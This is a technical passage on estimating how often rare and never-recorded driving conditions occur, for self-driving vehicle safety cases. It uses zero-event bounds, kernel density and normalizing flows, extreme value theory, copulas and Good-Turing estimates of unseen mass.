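The 3/T rule can understate the distance a test needs. Suppose a maker wants to show that stationary objects block the road less than once per 1,000 km. Driving 3,000 km without finding one would be enough. But if the true rate is one per 2,000 km, the chance of finding none over that distance is only 22%. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) calculates that, at this true rate, the maker would need to drive about 19,400 km for an 80% chance of success, and could find up to 12 objects and still pass.

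The maker also has to set the test distance in advance. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a test that has just failed, because each extension adds another chance of passing by luck when the true rate is too high. The test then no longer provides the stated 95% confidence.

### Weather services, road records and experts

Weather services, road authorities and vehicle registers have often recorded a condition for much longer than any test fleet has driven. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest taking obstacle counts from public data for the area the ODD covers, even if the evidence on the car's perception comes from a laboratory. They use a Poisson model for road segments of different lengths, with the expected count proportional to length.

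Outside records rarely use the unit that the safety case needs. A rain gauge records rainfall by clock hour, but a fleet does not drive equally at all hours. If rain exceeds the limit in 0.02% of the hours before noon and 0.10% of those after it, the average across all hours is 0.06%, but a fleet that does 80% of its driving after noon would exceed the limit in 0.084% of its driving hours.

Averaging can also hide short periods when a limit is exceeded. A ten-minute cloudburst at 25 mm an hour leaves about 4 mm in the gauge, so in an hourly record it looks like moderate rain, well below a limit of 10 mm an hour. The estimator needs records taken at intervals no longer than the time within which the vehicle would have to react, or a documented correction for the averaging.

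Where nobody has kept records, experts have to estimate how often conditions occur. Under ISO 26262, the standard for component faults, they assign exposure to one of five classes. Two engineers who disagree by one class differ by roughly a factor of ten. De Gelder and colleagues cite an experiment in which such ratings proved unreliable. Experts are more useful for identifying conditions missing from the data, which Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) call the knowledge-driven approach in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*. However, identifying a condition does not establish how often it occurs.

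Bayesian statistics can combine an expert's opinion with a count of events. The analyst expresses the opinion as a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible rates, and updates it with the data. With a flat prior, which favours no rate over another, the bound after T event-free hours is again 3/T. If the expert's opinion counts as much as 1,000 event-free hours, the bound becomes 3/(T + 1,000). For a fleet that has also driven 1,000 event-free hours, the opinion lowers the bound from 0.003 to 0.0015 per hour, and half of the evidence for the new bound is opinion.

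Even a prior meant to be neutral can affect the bound. Betschinske and colleagues discuss Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that puts more weight near zero. By the same calculation, it gives a bound of 1.9/T after no events, about a third lower than the flat prior gives from the same driving data. They recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a distribution. They are mainly concerned with system behaviour, which a small software change can alter. Software changes do not affect rainfall, so prior knowledge about it is safer to reuse.

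### What counts as one observation

All of these bounds assume independent events, and driving data contain far fewer of those than their size suggests. For example, if a million camera frames come from 200 drives of equal length and it rains throughout ten of the drives, 5% of the frames show rain. Treating each frame as an independent observation would give a 95% interval of 4.96% to 5.04%. But consecutive frames almost always have the same weather, so the drive is a better unit, and ten rainy drives out of 200 give an interval of about 2% to 9%. If those ten drives took place in only three storms, the storm is a better unit still, and the interval runs from about a fifth of the estimate to almost three times it, or roughly 1% to 15%.

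The same mistake can invalidate a zero-event bound. If a hundred cars each drive ten hours in one city during one dry week, they accumulate 1,000 hours, and 3/T gives a bound of 0.003 cloudbursts an hour. But the fleet has observed only one week of weather, which supports a bound of just three cloudbursts a week, too loose to be useful. Adding cars would help with cut-ins, because each car encounters different traffic, but not with cloudbursts, because all the cars are in the same weather. Likewise, data from May to September are of little use for estimating how often it snows, however many hours they contain.

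Dependence between frames also affects the chance of repeated errors. In a braking example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a car gets several chances to detect an obstacle as it approaches. If each of ten frames had an independent 1% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten would be 10⁻²⁰. If the same cause hides the obstacle in every frame, the chance is 1%. The researchers could not justify assuming independence, because successive sensor readings come from the same scene, so they based their bound on the second case.

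An estimator can check a Poisson interval by looking at how much the count varies from hour to hour. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, did this with 63 hours of data from one instrumented car. Twenty experienced drivers each drove the same 50 km route six times, on urban roads, rural roads and highways. With mᵢ events in hour i, N events in all and n hours, the variance of the estimated rate is:

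V = Σ(mᵢ − N/n)² / (n(n − 1))

If the events were Poisson, V would be close to N/n². The table compares the square roots of these two variances, which are the standard errors. The last column gives the number of independent events that would give the same relative uncertainty. The Poisson errors and the last column are calculated here from the published counts.

| Scenario | Events | Rate per hour | Poisson standard error | Standard error from hourly counts | Equivalent independent events |
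|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 0.57 | 1.2 | about 300 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 297 | 4.71 | 0.27 | 0.52 | about 80 |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 | about 180 |

The 297 cut-ins give an estimate only about as precise as 80 independent ones would. This is probably because the route mixes road types, so the rate is not constant, which violates the second Poisson condition. De Gelder and Op den Camp also tested whether the hourly counts were correlated with one another. They found no significant correlation for braking or cut-ins. For approaches to slower vehicles, neighbouring hours did appear to be correlated (p = 0.023), so the standard error for those approaches may be inaccurate. None of the three standard errors includes the uncertainty from the choice of route. Every hour came from the same 50 km, and a different 50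 km could have a quite different rate.

### The range of reasonably foreseeable conditions

A rate of 4.71 cut-ins an hour includes both gentle and dangerous cut-ins. Estimating how often a cut-in is closer than a given limit also requires the distribution of gaps.

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, combine the two. Their starting point was a proposed UN regulation under which an automated lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", without numbers for either word. For the first word they propose three steps:

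1. Choose the categories of scenario that can occur inside the ODD, such as cut-ins.
2. Estimate the exposure to each category, in occurrences per hour.
3. Fit a probability density to the parameters that describe each scenario, such as gap and speed, and find the range that the vehicle will leave less often than a tolerated rate.

Suppose a car meets five cut-ins an hour and its makers tolerate 0.001 cut-ins an hour beyond the specified limit. The limit should then be set so that 0.001 / 5 = 0.0002 of cut-ins, or one in 5,000, exceed it. Observing ten such cases takes about 50,000 cut-ins, or 10,000 hours of driving. Even then, the rate is uncertain by a factor of about two either way, since the 95% interval for a count of ten is 4.8 to 18.4. In 63 hours of data, the expected number of cases is 0.06.

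The 2022 case study allowed a much higher chance of exceedance, 1% per hour. Under that rule, the foreseeable range excludes cut-ins closer than 0.81 m, approaches to a stationary vehicle at 38.6 m/s (139 km/h) or more, and vehicles ahead that brake harder than 5.47 m/s². De Gelder and Op den Camp chose 1% because they had 63 hours of data, and they note that a large deployment may need a much lower figure. Half a million 15-minute trips a week would need one, because they total 125,000 hours and a 1% rule would leave about 1,250 cut-ins a week outside the range.

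Even at 1%, the limit of 0.81 m is at about the edge of what the car could have recorded, because one exceedance in 100 hours corresponds to an expected 0.63 in 63 hours. Its exact value depends on the fitted curve as well as on the cut-ins. The method also requires data that match the ODD, so a change of fleet or region requires new data.

The tolerated rate can be used directly in calculating the out-of-scope probability, as the exposure to cut-ins beyond the tested range. This works only if the manufacturers have tested the whole range and the fitted density is accurate near the edge of that range.

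### Kernel density estimation and its bandwidth

The fitted density in these studies is a kernel density estimate. It replaces each recorded scenario with a small bell-shaped hill and averages the hills. For N recorded scenarios x₁ to x_N, each described by d parameters, the estimate is:

f(x) = (1 / (N·hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

K is the shape of the hill, usually a Gaussian, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the hill's width. The data-based ODD of Christensen and colleagues also placed hills around records but merged repeated records. Here each repetition adds height, so the result reflects how often conditions were recorded.

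The estimate depends far more on the bandwidth h than on the kernel K, especially beyond the most extreme recorded value. For a single parameter with a Gaussian kernel, the estimated share of cases below a limit L is the average of Φ((L − xᵢ) / h) over the recorded values xᵢ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a log has 1,000 cut-ins, with the closest at 4, 5 and 6 m and the rest beyond 12 m, so that none is below the limit of 2 m.

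With a bandwidth of h = 1 m, the three closest records contribute 0.0228, 0.0013 and almost nothing, which gives a share of 0.000024. With h = 2 m, they contribute 0.159, 0.067 and 0.023, and the share is 0.00025. At five cut-ins an hour, the first bandwidth gives 0.00012 exceedances an hour and the second gives 0.0012. If the tolerated rate is 0.001 an hour, the limit passes with the first bandwidth and fails with the second, with the same records.

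De Gelder and colleagues choose h by leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove one record, compute the density at that point from the others, repeat this for every record and keep the h that maximizes the product of these densities. The procedure is objective, but most of the records are ordinary, so it produces a width that suits the middle of the data and applies the same width at the edge.

A Gaussian kernel also assigns some probability to impossible values, such as a negative gap. In their 2023 study, De Gelder and Op den Camp set the density to zero at those values and rescaled the rest. Such corrections are worth checking when a limit, such as a gap of 0.81 m, is close to the physical boundary.

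### How uncertain the resulting risk is

In the 2023 study, De Gelder and Op den Camp also estimated how much uncertainty the limited data add to a risk figure. For each type of scenario, they multiplied exposure by the probability of a crash, which they obtained by simulating a simple adaptive cruise control in scenarios drawn from the kernel estimate. They then used bootstrapping, resampling the recorded scenarios with replacement 1,000 times and each time refitting the density and recalculating the crash probability.

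| Scenario | Crash probability per scenario | Standard error from limited data | Standard error from limited simulations | Crashes per hour, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.0073 | 0.0015 | 0.00013 | 0.151 ± 0.033 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 0.0019 | 0.0014 | 0.00009 | 0.0089 ± 0.0066 |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 0.0092 | 0.0051 | 0.00013 | 0.043 ± 0.024 |

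These crash rates are very high because the controller was deliberately basic and no driver intervened, so the breakdown of the uncertainty is more informative than the rates themselves. Uncertainty about the crash probability accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in the risk, and uncertainty about the exposure accounts for most of the rest. The 63 hours of data were enough to estimate how often cars cut in, but not how often they cut in dangerously. More simulation would barely help, because the simulation error is already at most about a tenth of the error from limited data.

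The evidence is so thin that adding one event to the data visibly raised the estimated risk for the whole category. In that event, shortly before the 37th hour, the car was travelling at 27.9 m/s when it approached a vehicle travelling at 11.5 m/s.

The estimates also fell as the amount of data grew. With few records, cross-validation tends to select a wide bandwidth, which puts more probability into the extremes, where the crashes happen. A small dataset therefore tends to make the estimates pessimistic. This is the safer kind of error, but it isn't guaranteed in any particular case.

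Bootstrapping here misses two sources of uncertainty. It resamples scenarios one at a time, as if they were independent, so it does not reflect clustering by hour or route. Resampling whole drives would be more cautious. Bootstrapping also refits the same kind of density every time, so the error bars leave out the uncertainty from choosing kernel estimation.

### Kernels compared with normalizing flows

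That choice can matter more than everything in the table. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) compared a kernel density estimate with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to reshape a simple distribution into that of the data. They used 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They described each cut-in with four parameters: the speeds of the two vehicles, the sideways speed of the vehicle cutting in, and the gap. They fitted the models to between 10% and 100% of the data and repeated each experiment 50 times.

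The first test measured how much probability density each model gave to cut-ins not used to fit it. When the models were fitted to only 292 cut-ins, the kernel estimate did slightly better. With more data, the flow mostly did better, and its advantage was clear once more than 30% of the data was used.

The ranking changed when the researchers repeated the comparison with only the outermost unseen cut-ins. A cut-in counted as outermost if no other was larger in all four parameters or if no other was smaller in all four. The kernel estimate was significantly better when the models had 40% of the data or less, and the two were about equal when they had more.

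They then drew scenarios from each model and simulated the responses of a cautious driver model that other researchers have used as a benchmark for automated driving. The estimated probability of a collision was roughly 40 times higher with the kernel estimate than with the flow.

With enough data, the two models described the most extreme recorded cut-ins about equally well, but their collision estimates still differed by a factor of forty. The most plausible explanation is that collisions depend on cut-ins more extreme than any on record, and no held-out data can show which model is right about those. De Gelder and colleagues suspect that kernels put too much probability in the tails, but they acknowledge that flows may put too little there and that they had no true collision rate to compare with.

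For a safety case, it is sensible to calculate the exceedance rate with both models and report both results. If they agree, the limit probably lies within the data. If they don't, the higher figure is more defensible, but even that may be too low because a Gaussian kernel falls off very quickly. Four bandwidths beyond the closest record, it contributes only 0.00003.

### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

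Neither model is designed for extrapolation. Extreme value theory is, and its usual form for this purpose is the peaks-over-threshold method. The estimator picks a high threshold u, keeps only the observations above it and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, this excess approaches one family of curves as the threshold rises, the generalized Pareto distribution:

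P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines the typical size of exceedances, and the shape ξ determines how the tail behaves further out. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large values remain possible. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), which declines exponentially. If ξ is negative, X cannot exceed u − σ/ξ.

Suppose a fleet has driven 10,000 hours and met 50 separate storms in which the rain peaked above 10 mm an hour. Each storm contributes one peak, which keeps the observations roughly independent. The fleet therefore met storms above the 10 mm threshold at a rate of 0.005 per hour of driving. Engineers have tested the fallback in rain of up to 50 mm an hour and want to know how often storms will exceed that limit. With σ = 8 mm an hour, three values of ξ give the following results.

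| Shape ξ | Expected storms above 20 mm an hour, out of 50 | Share of storms above 50 mm an hour | Time between such storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 12 | 0 | Never |
| 0 | 14 | 0.7% | about 30,000 hours |
| 0.2 | 16 | 3.1% | 6,400 hours |

A sample of 50 is too small to tell 12, 14 and 16 storms apart. The standard error of ξ is about 1/√50, or 0.14, when the true value is near zero, so the data are compatible with all three rows. Yet under one row the fallback will never face rain beyond its tests, while under another it will do so every 6,400 hours. The safety case should use the upper end of the interval for ξ rather than the best fit. A fitted maximum is suspect unless there is also a physical limit.

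The threshold is also a compromise. If it is too low, ordinary rain affects the curve fitted to extreme rain, and if it is too high, too few storms remain to fit the curve. Refitting with several thresholds shows how much the estimate depends on this choice.

In studies described by Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and colleagues applied the method to measures of how close cars came to colliding in everyday driving. The predicted collision rates agreed with traffic statistics, and estimating them required much less driving than waiting for collisions would have. But the predictions depended heavily on the measure of closeness and on other choices in the analysis. Betschinske and colleagues found no published criteria for choosing the measure. A maker should choose the measure before seeing the results, or report the results for several.

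Extrapolation also assumes that whatever produced the recorded extremes will produce the larger ones. If all 50 storms were ordinary summer thunderstorms, their peaks contain no information about how intense the remains of a hurricane would be. Longer weather records might fix this, because they may include such a storm, but a better-fitting curve cannot.

### Conditions that occur together

Some rare conditions are combinations of ordinary ones. Rahmani and colleagues adopt a distinction between an edge case, in which one parameter reaches an extreme value, and a corner case, in which several normal conditions coincide, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. They note that many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters for estimation because the frequency of a combination depends on how the conditions in it are related.

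Multiplying the frequencies of two conditions can misstate how often they occur together if both vary with the season. If it is dark in 30% of a fleet's driving hours and raining in 10%, multiplication gives 3% for rain in darkness, but in many places both are more common in winter. The next table uses invented figures for a fleet that drives equally in both halves of the year.

| | Winter half | Summer half | Whole year |
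|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Rain | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Rain in darkness | 8% | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Within each half-year, rain is no more likely by night than by day. Over the whole year, rain and darkness still coincide 4.2% of the time, or 420 hours in 10,000, while multiplying their yearly rates predicts 300. In a climate where most rain falls on summer afternoons, multiplication would give too high a figure. From the yearly totals alone, the answer could be anywhere from zero to 10%, since rain in darkness cannot be more common than rain. If nobody has joint records, 10% is the safe figure. Hourly weather data and a table of sunset times would usually give a much better estimate.

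Kernel density estimates and normalizing flows avoid the shortcut of fitting each parameter separately, but they need enough data to cover the combinations of parameter values. Dividing each of four parameters into ten intervals makes 10,000 combinations, and the highD dataset supplied only 2,916 cut-ins, so most combinations would have no data.

A copula makes the problem smaller by separating how each quantity behaves on its own from how the quantities go together. For rain x and wind y, with cumulative distributions F₁ and F₂, the joint distribution is:

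F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

The copula C depends only on ranks, such as whether a storm was among the wettest 1% and the windiest 1%, and not on how many millimetres of rain fell. We can therefore estimate F₁ and F₂ from long weather records, and C from a shorter period with measurements of both rain and wind. If rain and wind are independent, C(u, v) = u·v.

The choice of copula is again an assumption about the tail. The Gaussian copula has the same dependence structure as the bivariate normal distribution, in which the most extreme values of two quantities rarely coincide unless the correlation is perfect. Under the Gumbel copula, they often coincide. Below, both copulas have the same overall association between rain and wind, a Kendall rank correlation of one third.

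| Model | Storms in the worst 1% for both | Storms in the worst 0.1% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Gaussian copula | 13 in 10,000 | 54 in 1,000,000 |
| Gumbel copula | 42 in 10,000 | 413 in 1,000,000 |

Assuming independence underestimates the probability that both extremes occur in the same storm by a factor of 13 to 42 at the 1% level and 54 to 413 at the 0.1% level, depending on the copula. The two copulas' estimates differ by a factor of three at the first level and almost eight at the second. A record of 1,000 storms might help to choose between them at the 1% level, where one predicts about one storm with both extremes and the other about four. At the 0.1% level, both predict fewer than 0.5 such storms, so the most likely count under either is zero. An estimator who needs the 0.1% figure can use the Gumbel value and state the assumption,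 or use the upper bound of 0.1% of storms, which requires no copula.

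## Estimating the chance of a kind of condition never recorded

Engineers can count cloudbursts or fit a curve to cut-ins because somebody has already named those conditions. They cannot do this for a kind that is missing from both the records and the developers' lists, as the electric scooter once was. The records still contain some information about such kinds, because a fleet that has met many kinds only once will probably keep meeting new ones. A simple estimate of the unseen mass, the total probability of all the kinds absent from a sample, has existed since 1953.

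### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a fleet makes n independent observations and sorts them into kinds, and f₁ of those kinds occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass M₀ is:

M₀ ≈ f₁ / n

McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that Alan Turing devised the Good-Turing estimator while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. For part of each key, an operator picked a three-letter sequence from a book. Operators tended to pick certain entries, such as those at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know the chance that the current entry had already been used. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis after the war.

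Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, derives the formula by leaving out one observation at a time. Suppose five of ten trips were in dry weather, three in rain, one in hail and one past a street parade. The hail trip would be new if left out, because none of the other nine had hail, and so would the parade trip. A dry or rainy trip would not be new, because others of its kind remain. Two of the ten trips would be new, so the estimated chance that the next trip is of a new kind is 0.2. In general, a left-out trip is new exactly when its kind occurs once in the whole sample, so the estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of trips.

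Strictly, this estimates the unseen mass after n − 1 trips. McAllester and Schapire show that this makes the estimate too high on average, by at most 1/n.

If 25 kinds occur once each in 10,000 trips, the estimated chance that a trip meets a kind never recorded is 25/10,000, or 0.0025. For a fleet that makes half a million trips a week, that is about 1,250 trips a week. Chance affects both the number of kinds seen once and which kinds the sample missed. If f₁ kinds occur exactly once and f₂ exactly twice in n trips, a common approximation for the standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n. With f₁ = 25 and f₂ = 10, this is √45/10,000, or 0.00067, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.0012 to 0.0038. A one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.0036.

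The approximation breaks down when few kinds of condition occur exactly once. If none do, the estimate is zero, but a kind with a probability of up to 3/n could plausibly have gone unrecorded in n trips. After 10,000 trips, an upper bound below 0.0003 is therefore not credible.

The leave-one-out argument also works when a trip contains several kinds of condition, as trips often do. Suppose the 25 kinds occurred on only 20 trips because some trips had two of them. The chance that the next trip includes a new kind is then about 20/10,000, or 0.0020, while the average number of new kinds per trip is 25/10,000, or 0.0025.

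### Guaranteed bounds and better estimators

McAllester and Schapire also prove an upper bound that holds for any set of kinds with any probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ:

M₀ ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n)

The constant comes from adding three error terms, each allotted a third of the permitted error probability δ. Missing kinds with a probability above 1/n contribute √3, rarer missing kinds contribute √2, and chance variation in f₁ contributes another √2, for a total of 4.56. For 10,000 trips and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0202, so the bound adds 0.092 to the estimate and comes to about 0.095. That is 26 times the approximate upper bound of 0.0036. Reducing the added term to 0.0025 would take 13.6 million trips.

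Part of this gap is unavoidable. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing lies between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, and that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/n. At 10,000 trips, these correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 0.008 and 0.005, both larger than the estimate of 0.0025. But Good–Turing's errors reach that size in cases very unlike the example. With 12,000 equally common kinds, for instance, 10,000 trips would leave 43% of the probability mass unseen and produce far more than the example's 25 kinds seen once. The approximate interval is therefore reasonable here, provided the safety case calls it approximate.

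To find more accurate estimators, Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, derived an exact formula for the expected unseen mass. Its first term is f₁/n, and its second subtracts f₂ divided by the number of possible pairs of observations. In the example, the second term is only 0.0000002. Using all the terms available from a sample removes almost all the bias, but the estimates then vary too much from sample to sample to be practical.

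They therefore wrote a search program that rearranges the formula in many equivalent ways and picks the version with the smallest estimated squared error for the sample. In experiments on simulated distributions, the squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's. When there were at least as many observations as kinds, the new estimators did better than Good–Turing in over 93% of runs. Reducing the squared error to 80% makes an interval about 11% narrower, so ±0.0013 would become ±0.0012. This improvement is worth having if the software is available, but changing the list of kinds can affect the estimate far more.

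### Testing whether a catalogue is complete

Developers also want to know when they can stop collecting data. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem, named after the question of how many football stickers someone has to buy to get the full set. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, and calculate each type's share.
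2. Add a hypothetical type with a chosen probability q, and scale down the other shares so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared at least once, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% or 99% of the repetitions.

If the developers have recorded more than this many scenarios without finding a new type, they treat the catalogue as complete for types with a probability of q or more.

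For one hypothetical type, a formula can replace the simulation. If a type has probability q, the chance that it never appears in n independent draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at about n = 3/q, as in the zero-event bound for rates, and to 1% at about n = 4.6/q.

One of the paper's invented catalogues has 45 types of motorway scenario and 50,000 recorded scenarios. For q = 0.0001 at 99%, the simulation requires 46,561 draws, so the 50,000 recorded scenarios are enough. For q = 0.00001 it requires 512,982, so data collection has to continue. Hauer and colleagues conclude from the first result that, with 99% probability, no new type with a probability of 0.0001 or more exists. The calculation supports the weaker claim that if one particular type of that probability existed, the developers would have had a 99% chance of recording it.

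Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the same test to categories that a neural network formed. They took 9,841 three-second scenarios, each with up to nine vehicles, from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The network reduced each scenario to a list of numbers and assigned it to the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed set of representative scenarios. Three versions of the network had codebooks of 64, 128 and 253 entries.

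The table gives the number of draws needed at 95%, with the 3/q rule for comparison.

| Catalogue | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/q rule | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Hauer: 45 motorway types, rarest 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer: 30 city types, rarest 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg: 64 categories | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg: 128 categories | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
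| Roßberg: 253 categories | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of the results match the rule when the hypothetical type is the rarest. An exception is 333,595, which is 11% too high. Every known type in that catalogue is far more common than the hypothetical type, so the excess is more likely due to an error in the simulation than to the catalogue. The numbers in the q = 0.001 column are large because the simulation has to draw every known type again, including those with a probability near 0.0001, even though the developers have already recorded them.

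Roßberg and colleagues say their results contradict the earlier finding that the number of types makes no difference. The two results are compatible if the probability of the rarest types is what matters, since a larger codebook tends to have rarer entries. Roßberg and colleagues also had to stop at 100,000 simulations, although the formula for precision required trillions, so the standard deviations are large, for example 5,552 on the figure of 29,986.

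With 9,841 scenarios, only the 64-category catalogue passes, and only for q = 0.001. Even this pass is weak evidence about roads, because the researchers balanced the data to contain roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and stretches without a lane change. The category shares therefore don't reflect how often each kind of scenario occurs on a motorway. The network also assigns every scenario to its nearest catalogue entry, even one unlike any other, so a catalogue built this way can't reveal a new kind unless somebody also checks how far each scenario lies from its entry.

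### One missing kind or a thousand

A completeness test limits how common any single missing kind is likely to be, but not how common all the missing kinds are together. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of 0.00001, which together make up 1% of all encounters. A developer collects 30,000 observations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing any given kind with a probability of 0.0001.

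Each of the 1,000 kinds stays missing with probability (1 − 0.00001)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 0.74. The expected unseen mass is therefore:

1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.74 = 0.0074

A given kind of condition with probability 0.0001 would probably have appeared in the log by now. Yet about one future encounter in 135 will be of a kind that the log does not contain. If each observation is a trip, a fleet that makes half a million trips a week will have about 3,700 such trips each week.

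Good–Turing detects this. The developer can expect about 222 kinds that occur exactly once, so the estimated chance of an unrecorded kind is 222/30,000, or 0.0074. The full coupon-collector simulation would also detect it, but the 3/q rule alone would not. The log would contain about 259 of the rare kinds, and the simulation would have to draw all of them again, which by the same arithmetic would require about 250,000 observations.

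In other cases the completeness test is more informative. If no kind occurs exactly once in 30,000 observations, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is zero, which doesn't show how common a missed kind could be. Under the 3/q rule, the largest plausible probability for any single missing kind is 0.0001. It makes sense to report both figures, but only the unseen mass can go into the out-of-scope probability p, because p covers all missing kinds together.

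Lee and Böhme estimate the number of unseen kinds with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. For large samples it is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In the example, where f₁ = 25 and f₂ = 10, it gives about 31 unseen kinds, with an average probability of 0.00008. The true number may be much higher, because the formula gives a lower bound.

### Heavy tails and fixing hazards one at a time

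In a heavy-tailed distribution, each rare kind of event has a tiny probability, but there are so many kinds that their total probability still matters. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety researcher Koopman argues that the conditions an automated vehicle meets follow such a distribution. He compares them to lottery prizes. The odds of a Powerball ticket winning the grand prize are 1 in 292 million, so a record of a million tickets will almost certainly not include the outcome people care about most. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile and similarly important.

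Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the argument to 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those data. If there are 50 such kinds of event, about 18 will be absent, and together those 18 will happen about once every 5.4 million miles. These unseen events could invalidate a claim that the vehicle has a fatal crash less than once in 100 million miles, even if the vehicle handled everything in the data perfectly.

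The size of the problem depends on how the total probability of the rare kinds is divided among them. In each row below, rare kinds together make up 1% of encounters.

| Rare kinds | Probability of each | Kinds found in 30,000 draws | Unseen mass after 30,000 draws | Unseen mass after 300,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 259 | 0.0074 | 0.0005 |
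| 100,000 | 0.0000001 | 300 | 0.0100 | 0.0097 |

A developer who fixes each hazard after recording it will soon finish if there are only ten kinds of hazard. If there are 100,000 kinds, finding and fixing 300 hazards in 30,000 draws leaves the risk almost unchanged, because each fix removes only one encounter in ten million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a vehicle acceptably safe. Koopman and Wagner extend this conclusion to SOTIF, where developers gradually add to a catalogue of triggering conditions. If the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any maker can afford.

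Koopman gives two further reasons to doubt that fixing hazards one by one will be enough. First, a new kind of hazard can be a combination of familiar things. A person with a hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed pole or a construction worker about to turn the sign to "slow", and the car should behave differently in each case. Second, retraining may fail. He cites a press report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

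The argument is weaker if one fix works for many kinds. For example, a vehicle that slows for any large unidentified object does not need a separate fix for each object. The 2018 post also predicts that such generalising will help. Suppose the 1,000 kinds in the table fall into 100 groups of ten, and a fix for any member works for the whole group. Each group then has a probability of 0.0001, and 30,000 draws find about 95 of the 100. The mass without a fix is 0.0005 instead of 0.0074. Developers have to show by testing that the fix works across the group, including on members they did not use to develop it.

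Koopman argues for a heavy tail from experience, not measured frequencies, and different ODDs probably have different tails. A fleet operator can measure the tail of its own ODD by repeating the Good–Turing estimate as the log grows. Suppose 8 kinds have been seen exactly once after 1,000 trips, 25 after 10,000 and 79 after 100,000. The estimates are 0.008, 0.0025 and 0.00079, so ten times as much driving reduces the unseen mass only by a factor of about three. If this continues, the estimate will reach 0.00025 after a million trips. If there were only a few rare kinds, the number seen exactly once would instead fall towards zero.

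If the unseen mass falls this slowly, a maker cannot easily reduce p and has to rely more on the detection rate s and the fallback's success probability m. Koopman notes that robotaxi companies already do this by having remote staff help when a vehicle is unsure. This works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, a problem he considers far from solved.

### Kinds recorded too rarely

A kind of condition that appears twice in the log is hardly better tested than one that never appears, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) counts both. It measures the total probability of all kinds that occur fewer than τ times in the sample, where τ is the number of examples the developers consider sufficient. This equals the unseen mass when τ = 1, and setting τ = 20 would match a rule that treats any condition with fewer than 20 separate drives as a data gap.

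Leaving out one observation works here as well. A hidden trip belongs to a kind with fewer than τ other examples if that kind occurs at most τ times in all. The estimate is therefore:

B(τ) ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃ + … + τ·f_τ) / n

Suppose that 25 kinds of condition occur once in 10,000 trips, 10 occur twice, 6 three times, 5 four times and 4 five times. For τ = 5, the sum is 25 + 20 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 103, so the estimate is 0.0103, about four times the unseen mass alone.

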